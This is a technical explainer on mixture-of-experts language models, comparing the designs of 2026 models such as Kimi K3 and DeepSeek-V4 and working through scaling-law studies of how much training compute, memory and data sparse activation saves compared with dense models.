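The published dimensions show that the increase came from adding expert layers and using more parameters in each. In each of K2's 60 expert layers, a token uses nine experts with 44 million parameters each, or 396 million in all. In each of K3's 92 expert layers, it uses about 712 million: 528 million in the 16 routed experts, 132 million in the two shared experts (if they have the same inner width as the routed ones) and 51 million in the projections that shorten and restore the token's vector.

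| Active parameters (billions) | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert layers | 24 | 66 |
| Everything else, mostly attention | 9 | 39 |
| Total | 33 | 104 |

About 40% of the increase thus lies outside the expert layers, in parameters that every token uses.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts Moonshot AI's strategic reason for building a bigger model. The company argues that open developers had advanced quickly in using compute after a model's release, for longer reasoning and work as an agent, but that their models had remained at around a trillion parameters. It argues that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless open developers also scaled up the compute used before release, on model size and training data. DeepSeek put more of its effort into processing long texts more efficiently, although its flagship V4-Pro still has a third more active parameters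 than V3.

### Where the designs still differ

The large 2026 models with published expert counts range in sparsity from 24 (K2-Horizon) to 64 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Moonshot AI chose 384 experts for Kimi K2 because adding experts kept lowering the loss in its small-scale tests with active parameters held fixed. It stopped at a sparsity of 48 because more experts would have made the system harder to run.

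SK Telecom instead chose its number of experts by starting from the computation available to it, about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips. It used that to set a target for total parameters, which, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, meant raising the number of routed experts from the 192 in its previous model. The company picked 256, a power of two and a multiple of 128, because such numbers divide evenly across chips and suit matrix-multiplication software. It also prioritized fast serving over the most efficient use of training compute. A developer's chips and schedule may therefore influence its expert count as much as any finding about quality.

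Developers also disagree about shared experts. gpt-oss has none, while Moonshot AI used one in K2 and two in K3. Developers differ, too, on how many of the first layers, if any, should be dense. Arcee planned three dense layers for Trinity Large but used six to keep routing stable. Moonshot AI reduced DeepSeek-V3's three dense layers to one, and DeepSeek-V4 has none.

Making the first layer dense hardly affects computation. A.X K2's dense layer has an inner width of 18,432, the same as the combined width of the nine experts that a token uses in each of the other layers. But the dense layer has 0.4 billion parameters, while an expert layer has 11.3 billion, so this choice lowers the model's total parameter count by about 1.6% and leaves the active count unchanged.

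The smaller K2-Horizon model has experts in its attention layers too. Attention copies information from earlier tokens as vectors called values, which an ordinary layer computes with the same matrices for every token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces Mixture-of-Value Attention, which has 64 value experts per layer and uses four for each token. The larger model in the family has ordinary attention.

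### Models that stayed dense

When Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 2024, it said it had chosen a dense design to keep training stable. Less than a year later, it switched to a mixture-of-experts design with Llama 4. Developers can now train mixture-of-experts models far larger than Llama 3.1, including the largest models in the table.

The dense models that remain are mostly small. Qwen3 includes six, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and K2-Horizon includes four, from 0.9 to 32 billion. The K2-Horizon team designed the smallest for phones and other devices with little memory. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter versions are for assistants and coding tools on consumer hardware, and for researchers who want a model they can easily fine-tune. Mixture-of-experts models are a poor fit for such devices because they store many parameters they rarely use, and the devices run out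 of memory before computing power.

That argument is weaker for the 32-billion-parameter version. Both it and the 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model are meant for organisations that run their own assistants, and the mixture-of-experts model takes up about as much memory but computes with a seventh as many parameters. Releasing both lets researchers compare a dense and a sparse model from the same developer.

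### What closed developers have disclosed

Among companies with closed models, Google has said the most about its use of mixture-of-experts. Its 2024 technical report describes Gemini 1.5 as a sparse mixture-of-experts Transformer, and in 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro the same way. It has not published their parameter or expert counts, so their activation ratios are unknown. Alibaba also described its closed model Qwen2.5-Max as a large mixture-of-experts model.

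OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or size in its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. The gpt-oss models show that OpenAI can build mixture-of-experts models, but not how it builds its closed ones. Anthropic's model cards for Claude through 2025 also omit the layer design and parameter count.

Sometimes a model's design becomes public when its developer releases the weights. In March 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok-1, which had until then run only in the company's own chatbot. It has 314 billion parameters in total and selects two of eight experts, like Mixtral. In July 2026, systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* noted that Meta had published neither the size nor the expert design of Muse Spark, and that any claim about its architecture was speculation. In October Meta released the weights of version 1.2, which has 816 billion total parameters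 and 42 billion active ones, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports. These figures don't establish the size of the earlier versions.

### Why benchmark scores cannot isolate sparsity

Any trend between these models' activation ratios and their test scores is hard to interpret, because the models differ in much more than their experts, and the other differences can have large effects.

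DeepSeek tested V4-Flash and V3.2 under identical conditions, before either had any training beyond predicting text. V4-Flash has less than half as many total parameters and about a third as many active ones, but it scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. It scored 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, but 57.4 to 60.5 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek credits a combination of architecture, better data and improved training, so the comparison doesn't show whether V4-Flash's slightly lower activation ratio, 4.6% against 5.5%, made it better.

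A.X K2 scored more than 30 percentage points higher than its predecessor, A.X K1, on some benchmarks, despite training on fewer tokens (8.5 trillion against about 10 trillion). SK Telecom attributes the improvement mainly to the newer model's training data, which it filtered more strictly and which contained far more code and examples of tool use. A.X K2 also has more experts, with the active parameter count unchanged at 33 billion, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of adding experts.

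Scores can change a great deal while the architecture stays the same. Mistral AI previewed Mistral Large 4 three weeks before releasing its weights, and spent those weeks on further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Stanciuc reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a command-line window, rose from 28% to 41%. In Mistral AI's chart of the results, Kimi K3 scores 21%, although it has twice as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, and the much smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 31%.

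Test conditions also differ. On coding tasks, a model works through a harness, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. For several benchmarks, Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. The choice of harness may matter little for K3, because its score moved by less than one point in the two cases where Moonshot tried a second one. There is a bigger problem with the results on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. K3 scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 35, but Claude Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Results also depend on how much reasoning a model does. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it reasoned for longer, which uses up some of the computation that its smaller size saves.

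The two mid-sized K2-Horizon models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, come closest to a fair comparison. They have similar total sizes and were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. But it also has value experts and a new kind of gate in its attention layers, so its results can't be credited entirely to its feed-forward experts.

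## How much training compute does sparse activation save?

In controlled comparisons, sparse activation has reduced training compute by a factor of about two to more than twenty. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the studies measured the saving and how much text they trained each model on. The best-tested estimate is a six- to sevenfold saving, from two models that the Chinese company Ant Group trained on the same trillion tokens.

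### Three ways to state a saving

The saving from sparse activation can be expressed as a lower loss for the same training compute, less compute for the same loss, or the size of the larger dense model that the sparse model matches. These measures give very different numbers for the same gap. Each doubling of a dense model's parameters lowers its loss by only about 5%, so a sparse model with a 10% lower loss than a dense model with the same active parameters would match a dense model about four times as large.

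Four times the size means four times the compute if both models train on the same number of tokens. But a developer who can choose the amount of text would not train the dense model that way. For any compute budget, one combination of model size and token count, called compute-optimal, gives the lowest loss. A smaller dense model trained on more text may reach the same loss with less compute.

### Savings that shrank as models grew

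In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta compared dense models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters with sparse models of 15 billion to 1.1 trillion. Each sparse model had the same number of layers and the same width as one of the dense models, but every second layer had 512 experts, two of which ran on each token. The team trained every model on 300 billion tokens.

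The researchers estimated the saving by interpolating between models to find how much compute each design needed for a given score. For example, the 52-billion-parameter sparse model averaged 68.2 on six tasks after 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Two dense models scored 66.8 and 69.6 after 3.57 and 7.08 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Since 68.2 is halfway between their scores, a matching dense model would need about √(3.57 × 7.08) = 5.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3.9 times as much as the sparse one. The same calculation gives a saving of 2.3 times for the 207-billion-parameter sparse model. At the score of the largest dense model, which took 32.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the saving is about twofold.

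The saving also depended on the test text. On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, sparse models matched dense ones that had used 8 to 16 times as much compute. On the Pile, whose sources were mostly different, the factor was only 2 to 4.

Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may not have suited sparse models. They tried only one number of experts and took their training settings from GPT-3. Their data contained only 112 billion tokens, so they trained each model on it almost three times over.

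Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted a formula to a similar decline. Their 168 models at DeepMind had between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts in every other layer, with one expert per token. They tested hash routing, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a faster version of BASE's balanced assignment. In its simpler form, the formula is

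log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters, E the number of experts, and the logarithms are to base 10. Without the term containing c, doubling the experts would lower the loss by the same percentage at every model size. In the experiments, however, the benefit shrank. With the BASE-style router, doubling the experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% in the smallest models and 1.3% in the largest.

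The slope of log L with respect to log E is b + c log N. It is negative for small models and reaches zero at

N = 10^(−b/c)

Clark and colleagues estimated that adding experts would no longer help above 937 billion active parameters for the BASE-style router, 85 billion for the reinforcement learning router and 83 billion for the hashing router.

Their full formula also makes the benefit level off when there are very few or very many experts. With its published coefficients, a BASE-style model with 64 experts would match these dense models:

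| Active parameters | Matching dense model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 94 million | 6.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion | 3.0 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |

The last row is far outside the tested range, and the predicted limits are even less certain. Because b/c is an exponent, tiny errors in either coefficient change the limits substantially. Calculating the limits from the printed three-decimal coefficients gives 32 billion instead of 85 billion for reinforcement learning and 215 billion instead of 83 billion for hashing. Clark and colleagues warn that a change of 0.01 in b could move the reinforcement-learning limit to 9 billion. They also trained one model with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, and it clearly beat its dense counterpart.

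A more basic problem is that every model in the main experiment trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. That is about 8,700 tokens per active parameter for the smallest model and 100 for the largest. A model at the 937-billion-parameter limit would get 0.14 tokens per active parameter. Clark and colleagues expected the limits to rise with longer training.

### Letting the training text grow

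Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the length of training as well as the size of the experts. They ran more than 100 experiments with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, 16 to 130 billion tokens and a sparsity of 64. Granularity ranged from 1 (experts as wide as a standard feed-forward network) to 16. They fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

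where G is granularity, D is the number of training tokens, and N is now total parameters, without the input and output tables. For dense models the g term drops out.

| Coefficient | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g | 2.1 | – |
| γ | 0.58 | – |
| c | 0.47 | 0.47 |

One of the compute-optimal designs they list has a billion active parameters, a granularity of 16 and 28.94 billion training tokens, and takes 1.93 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At a sparsity of 64, each layer in their design stores 43 times as many parameters as it uses, so N is 43 billion. The saving can be calculated as follows:

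1. **Granularity:** 16^0.58 = 4.99, and 2.1/4.99 = 0.42. Adding 18.1 gives 18.52.
2. **Model size:** (4.3 × 10¹⁰)^0.115 = 16.7, and 18.52/16.7 = 1.11.
3. **Data:** (2.894 × 10¹⁰)^0.147 = 34.5, and 30.8/34.5 = 0.89.
4. **Loss of the sparse model:** 0.47 + 1.11 + 0.89 = 2.47.
5. **Matching dense model:** its size and data terms must add up to 2.00. The cheapest solution is 4.0 billion parameters and 175 billion tokens, which makes the terms 16.3/(4.0 × 10⁹)^0.126 = 1.00 and 26.7/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.127 = 1.00.
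6. **Compute of the dense model:** 6 × 4.0 × 10⁹ × 1.75 × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 22 times as much as the sparse model.

Krajewski and colleagues list a loss of 2.491 for this design, probably because they used unrounded coefficients. Using that loss would lower the saving to 19-fold. They summarize the saving as 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs, rising to more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵.

The three measures can differ widely, as the same example shows. With the sparse model's compute budget, the best dense model would reach a loss of 2.90 instead of 2.47. The dense model that matches the sparse one with the least training compute has four times its active parameters. But if the dense model could train only on the same 28.94 billion tokens, it would need about 42 billion parameters, nearly as many as the sparse model stores. The sparse model's "dense equivalent" could therefore have 4 billion or 42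 billion parameters, depending on how much text the dense model can train on.

Small experts account for about half of the saving. With a granularity of 1 and the same size and data, the sparse model's loss would be 2.57 and the saving about 11-fold.

These estimated savings rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had only about 86 million active parameters, and no run can have used much more than 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The example is 12 times larger, and the estimate for 10²⁵ FLOPs assumes more than 100,000 times the tested compute.

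Krajewski and colleagues concluded that sparse models are more efficient at every size, if each model is trained on the right amount of text. In their formula, the data term shrinks faster for sparse models as tokens are added (β is 0.147, compared with 0.127 for dense models), so the advantage grows when model size and data grow together. They argue that Clark and colleagues found a limit because, at a fixed training length, very large models have too little data, and the shortage hurts dense models less.

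The published coefficients don't fully support this explanation. At 130 billion tokens, the data term is already smaller for the sparse model (0.72 against 1.04), and the formula gives no limit there either. *Towards Greater Leverage*, the Ant Group study, gives a more convincing reason. It fitted compute-optimal size and data for both designs and found that sparse models do best with less computation per token and more tokens than dense ones. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, its formulas give an optimum of about 34 billion tokens for a sparse model and 22 billion for a dense one. Training both on the same number of tokens can therefore leave the sparse model further from its best result.

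### The best sparsity for each budget

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked how sparse a model should be for a given amount of training compute. They used five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs and varied sparsity from 1 (dense) to 50. At every budget, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose, provided there was no limit on total parameters. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute. Limiting total parameters changes this result, as the next section explains.

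With s for sparsity, N for total parameters and D for tokens, their fitted formula is

L = 16,612/N^0.596 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 0.46/s^0.167 + 17.3 × (s/N)^0.16 + 0.94

The first two terms have the same form as in a dense scaling law. In the fourth term, N/s is roughly the number of active parameters, so the loss depends on both the total and active parameter counts.

The formula implies a saving over dense models, though Abnar and colleagues don't state one. A model that uses one of 20 experts activates about a fifteenth of its parameters, counting attention. With 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute, its lowest loss would be about 2.08, versus 2.27 for a dense model. The dense model would need roughly seven times as much compute to reach 2.08.

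This is a rough figure, because the formula can't be right for very large models. Its third term depends only on sparsity, so even with unlimited parameters and data, a dense model's loss would never fall below 1.40, while a model with a sparsity of 50 could reach 1.18. Krajewski and colleagues ruled out such differences in their formula, because the lowest possible loss should depend on how predictable the text is and not on the architecture. The Apple formula also fitted the data used to build it much better (an R² of 99%) than it fitted the models with a sparsity of 50 that were set aside for testing (68%).

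*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same qualitative result after fitting the same type of formula to new training runs, separately for each granularity. At all five of its compute budgets, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the models that achieved it had more total parameters and fewer active ones.

### Ant Group's sevenfold saving

*Towards Greater Leverage* estimates the saving directly as efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a sparse model needs. The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, mostly using 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs each. They first found suitable learning rates and batch sizes for dense and sparse models at each compute budget. At larger budgets, sparse models worked best with much bigger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense models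 did.

They then varied the number of experts while keeping the computation per token constant. The loss fell all the way down to the lowest share of active experts they tried, 0.8%. Their formula for the leverage is

EL = (A + 0.0163)^p, where p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.0167 (log₂ G)² − 0.117 log₂ G

A is the share of experts that run on each token, including shared experts, and C is the training compute in FLOPs. G is granularity, which the paper defines as twice the model's width divided by an expert's inner width. The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms, but the bases used here reproduce its results. With A = 0.031, G = 12 and C = 10²², the first part is 0.0473 and p is −0.65, so the leverage is 7.2. With the same A and G but C = 10²⁰, it would be 4.6. The added 0.0163 makes the gain level off as the share of active experts approaches zero.

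Because 10²² FLOPs was about 30 times the largest budget in these experiments, the team tested the prediction with two bigger models. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. Each token uses 12 of its 384 routed experts and one shared expert. The dense model has 6.1 billion parameters, 7.2 times as many as Ling-mini-beta activates per token. The team trained both on the same trillion tokens.

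The saving would be about sevenfold if the two models had ended with the same loss. The dense model learned faster at first, but the gap in loss had narrowed to about 0.01 by the end. The paper is inconsistent about which model finished ahead, but by Krajewski and colleagues' dense formula, a difference of 0.01 changes the estimated saving by only about 10%.

Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0. The sparse model had a higher average in every category, including code (39.8 against 36.9) and mathematics (34.7 against 32.9). But it scored much lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

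The sevenfold figure is a ratio of active parameters, which leaves out the compute attention uses to compare tokens. The dense model is twice as wide and has 28 layers to the sparse model's 20, so it uses only 2.8 times as much compute for these comparisons. With training passages of about 8,000 tokens, the length both models support, the saving in total FLOPs would be closer to sixfold. The sevenfold figure also comes from a single pair of models at one level of sparsity.

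The same study looked at how to divide compute between attention and the feed-forward layers. Giving attention 30 to 40% of the FLOPs worked best or nearly so, and results changed little between 20 and 50%. Making the first few layers dense also had little effect. The share of active experts mattered much more than either choice.

### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Before building Kimi K2, Moonshot AI ran sparsity experiments that changed only the total number of experts, keeping eight routed experts and one shared expert active for each token. According to the Kimi K2 report, reaching a validation loss of 1.5 at a sparsity of 48 took 1.69 times less compute than at a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than at 16, and 1.15 times less than at 32.

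Each doubling of sparsity from 8 to 32 therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, and the benefit showed no sign of shrinking between 32 and 48. But the experiment did not include a dense model, so it only shows how much compute a developer saves by making an already sparse model sparser, not how much a sparse model saves over a dense one.

Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. This figure also compares two sparse models, and it includes the effects of many changes besides the slightly sparser expert layers. Multiplying 2.5 by Ant Group's sevenfold saving would not give K3's advantage over a dense model, because a dense model could use many of the same improvements.

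### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the savings over dense models. The figures for Clark and colleagues and Abnar and colleagues are calculated from their formulas.

| Study | Experts per token | Training text | Saving | With more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | 2 of 512 | 300 billion tokens for every model | 3.9 to 2.0 (task scores) | Falls |
| Clark and colleagues | 1 of 64 | 130 billion tokens for every model | 6.3 to 3.0 | Falls |
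| Krajewski and colleagues | 16 of 1,024 | Optimal for each model | 20 to over 40 | Rises |
| Abnar and colleagues | 1 of 20 | Optimal for each model | About 7 | – |
| *Towards Greater Leverage* | About 3% | Over three times the optimum | 4.6 to 7.2 | Rises |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the estimates use the same measure. The scaling laws all use loss on text similar to the training data, so they should be compared with the 8- to 16-fold saving that Artetxe and colleagues found on such text, not with their two- to fourfold saving on task scores. A developer who cares about performance on unfamiliar material should probably expect a smaller saving than the scaling laws predict.

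The estimated saving also depends on the choice of dense baseline. In the worked example, the sparse model uses 22 times less training compute than the most compute-efficient dense model that matches it. Compared with a dense model trained on the same tokens, it would use 37 times less. The extra saving comes entirely from giving the second dense model a poor combination of size and data.

Training settings can favour either design. *Towards Greater Leverage* attributes part of its disagreement with Krajewski and colleagues to their use of the same settings across experiments, and part to their sparser models. The scaling laws also omit factors. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, none of which includes all four of total parameters, active parameters, training tokens and granularity. Any factor a law omits stays fixed at the value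 used in the experiments.

Extrapolation magnifies all of these differences because dense loss curves are so flat. In the worked example, changing the sparse model's loss by 0.02 moved the saving from 22-fold to 19-fold. A small error in a fitted exponent has a much larger effect when the formula is applied to a model thousands of times bigger than those used to fit it.

Whether the saving grows with scale depends on those exponents. If the part of the loss above its lower limit falls as the same power of compute for both designs, sparse activation saves a constant factor at every scale. The saving grows only if the sparse model's loss falls faster. Two studies found slow growth, with each tenfold increase in compute raising the saving by about 15% in Krajewski and colleagues' estimates and 26% in Ant Group's formula for its recommended design. Abnar and colleagues found no significant change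 across their budgets in how steeply the loss fell with sparsity. There is good evidence that sparse activation reduces training compute several-fold at the scales these groups tested, but much weaker evidence that the saving keeps growing in models as large as Kimi K3.

### Starting from a dense model

A developer with a trained dense model can convert it into a sparse one instead of training from scratch, a method called upcycling. In its basic form, the developer copies the feed-forward network into every expert, adds a new router, keeps the attention layers and continues training. The experts start identical and become different because the router sends them different tokens.

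Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling*. Their converted T5 and image models clearly outperformed the dense originals after extra training that used about half as much compute as the original training. A developer who already has the dense model needs only this extra compute, but one who has to train it first needs about one and a half times the dense model's training compute in total.

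The advantage of upcycling also fades with longer training. The OLMoE team converted a dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with a sparse model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what the dense model had used. Upcycling therefore makes most sense for a short training run when a trained dense model already exists.

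## Does the advantage survive when memory and data are also held equal?

A sparse model that beats a dense one at equal training compute usually stores far more weights, about 35 times as many for the Switch models. Dense models also improve as they grow, so part of the advantage may come from size rather than sparsity. Comparing models at equal compute does little to help a developer whose chips can hold only 7 billion parameters decide whether to use all of them on every token. Text can also be scarce, and sparse models do best with longer training runs. A stricter test would hold total parameters, training compute and the amount of distinct text equal.

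### Less compute per token, more tokens

Fixing total parameters and compute still leaves the sparse model one advantage. Rearranging the FLOP rule gives

training tokens ≈ compute / (6 × activation ratio × total parameters)

A model that activates a fifth of its parameters uses about a fifth as much compute per token as a dense model of the same total size, so with equal total compute it can train on about five times as many tokens. If it may use only the dense model's text, it has to go through that text about five times.

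Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) ran this test at Fudan University and the company StepFun in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They first searched for a good sparse design and settled on one dense layer followed by expert layers, with a shared expert about as wide as the selected routed experts combined. They also tuned the shape of the dense models. Then they varied the activation ratio while keeping total parameters and compute fixed.

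The table shows the larger models, which have about 6.5 billion parameters and used 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOPs each. Bits per character measure prediction loss on held-out text, so lower is better. In the last column, every model had the same 68 billion tokens of distinct text.

| Activation ratio | Training tokens (billions) | Bits per character, all new text | Passes through 68 billion tokens | Bits per character, repeated text |
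|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 605 | 0.4665 | – | – |
| 11.2% | 511 | 0.4624 | 7.5 | 0.4656 |
| 13.4% | 443 | 0.4580 | 6.5 | 0.4618 |
| 15.6% | 390 | 0.4571 | 5.7 | 0.4601 |
| 20.1% | 316 | 0.4543 | 4.6 | 0.4590 |
| 26.2% | 250 | 0.4580 | 3.7 | 0.4597 |
| 30.1% | 221 | 0.4588 | 3.2 | 0.4603 |
| 53.4% | 130 | 0.4670 | – | – |
| Dense | 68 | 0.4736 | 1 | 0.4736 |

The best sparse model activated 20% of its parameters and had a 4.1% lower loss than the dense model. With the same compute, it was trained on 4.6 times as many tokens rather than five, because the compute for attention shrank by less than the compute for the weights. When limited to the same distinct text as the dense model, it kept three quarters of its lead. In that setting, it roughly matched a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute and almost twice as much text.

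The advantage of sparse models was smaller at 2 billion parameters. The best sparse model again had an activation ratio of about 20%, and its score of 0.4857 was 1.3% better than the dense model's 0.4921 (lower is better). Sparse models beat the dense model only at activation ratios between about 15% and 48%, and a dense model with 1.75 times the compute beat all of them.

The sparse model's lead seems to shrink as the dense model gets more text per parameter. It was 0.0193 bits when the dense model trained on 10 tokens per parameter, and 0.0064 at 30. In a pair with 3.3 billion parameters, the dense model trained on 19 tokens per parameter and the sparse one led by 0.0086, although the sparse model went through its text 2.7 times. The bigger lead at 7 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that the advantage grows with size. DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2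 trillion tokens, almost 300 per parameter, where extra text probably helps less.

Results on practical tasks were also weaker than expected from the loss. After fine-tuning, the 20% model trained on new text beat the dense model with 1.9 times the compute on 12 of 16 tests, while the one trained on repeated text won only four. The repeated-text model scored 24.6 on MMLU, about what guessing gives on four-option questions, compared with 32.9 for the new-text model. Li and colleagues conclude that repetition mainly harms knowledge. They published the trained models and the proportions of their text mix, but the text is private, so other groups can't reproduce the training exactly.

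### A scaling law for limited memory

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one formula to more than 280 dense and sparse models with up to 5 billion total parameters:

L = a Ê^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when there are very few or very many. The sparse models have full-sized experts and use one per token. For a fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to a model-size term, a data term and a constant:

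dense: L = 30.36/N^0.1817 + 53.98/D^0.1965 + 1.364

four experts: L = 24.85/N^0.1731 + 87.70/D^0.2192 + 1.364

The exponent of D is larger for the sparse model, so its data term falls faster with more text. The next table applies the two equations to models with 1.1 billion total parameters.

| | Dense | Four experts | Dense, as much text as the sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 1.1 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
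| Training tokens (billions) | 8 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Relative compute | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Model-size term | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.691 |
| Data term | 0.611 | 0.481 | 0.507 |
| Predicted loss | 2.666 | 2.641 | 2.562 |

At equal size and compute, the sparse model does better by 0.025. Its size term is worse, but training on more text more than makes up for that. The dense model would do clearly better if it trained on the same 20.7 billion tokens. The sparse model's advantage at equal memory in this example therefore comes from the additional tokens it can train on with the same compute. The two mid-sized K2-Horizon models fit this pattern. They are similar in total size and were trained on the same text, and the dense one did as well or slightly better.

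Ludziejewski and colleagues tested the prediction by training models with 1.1 billion total parameters. The models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model trained with the same compute. They also need 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, respectively, to run. The four-expert model has fewer and narrower layers, so its KV cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens, is less than half the size of the dense model's.

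According to the paper's rule of thumb, a model with E experts, for E up to eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. Following the rule can take extra compute. In the example above, a model with four experts trained on 32 billion tokens would need about 1.5 times the dense model's FLOPs.

The benefit of extra tokens also shrinks as training gets longer. By the formula, the four-expert model loses its lead once the dense model has trained on roughly 45 billion tokens, about 40 per parameter. This point is uncertain because the two predicted losses differ there by less than the formula's typical error of about 0.005. The next table gives the best number of experts for three amounts of chip memory, which must hold the weights and a KV cache for 16,000 tokens. An entry of 1 means a dense model.

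| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models perform better when compute is plentiful and memory is tight. At two bytes per parameter, 24 gigabytes hold at most 12 billion parameters. With 10²³ FLOPs, a dense model of that size can already train on 1.4 trillion tokens, so using all its parameters helps more than training on more text. All four rows are extrapolations, since the largest training runs used only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Smaller experts, which the study did not test, might shift the boundary in favour of sparse models.

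### When text runs short

Repeated tokens help less than new ones, and repetition harms sparse models sooner than dense models with the same number of active parameters. Jha and colleagues trained models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, keeping the total number of tokens fixed while reducing the amount of distinct text. At the smallest size, dense models performed almost as well with eight passes over the same text, while sparse models began to get worse at four. The sparse models still had lower loss than the dense ones at 16 passes, but higher loss by 32. The pattern was nearly the same for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

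Total parameters seem to determine how much repeating training data harms a model. Repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters more than a sparse model with 158 million in total, and less than a sparse model with 244 million. A dense model with the same total parameters as a sparse one would therefore probably overfit about as much. That may be why Li and colleagues' sparse model kept most of its lead after more than four passes over the data.

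Routing may also contribute. A tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore sees mostly the same small share of the text on every pass. Strong dropout let sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes, but it made predictions worse when there was little repetition. No method fully matched training on new text.

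Two theoretical papers disagree about how much data a sparse model needs. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an error bound that grows with active parameters, plus a term for the number of possible routes. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, find that the worst-case error grows with total parameters. A simple case shows why. Suppose K experts have d parameters each, and n training examples go to one expert each, in equal shares. Every expert learns from n/K examples, so its error is proportional to

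d / (n/K) = Kd/n

The error depends on the total number of expert parameters, Kd, even though each example uses only d of them. For linear experts, Ghosh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's proof includes only the parameters active for one input, and seems not to account for different inputs training different experts. Neither bound applies directly to language-model training, but Jha and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the error depends on total parameters.

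### Does the best ratio change with model size?

Li and colleagues found that an activation ratio of about 20% worked best at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and suggest that the best ratio doesn't depend on model size. But Abnar and colleagues found that, with total parameters and compute fixed, larger models did best with greater sparsity.

Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to undertraining. Abnar and colleagues' sweep included models with up to 30 billion parameters and a compute budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, enough to train a dense model of that size on fewer than 0.6 billion tokens. A model trained on so little data gains a great deal when each token takes less compute, because it can train on more tokens. Li and colleagues raised the compute along with the size, so their larger models were less undertrained.

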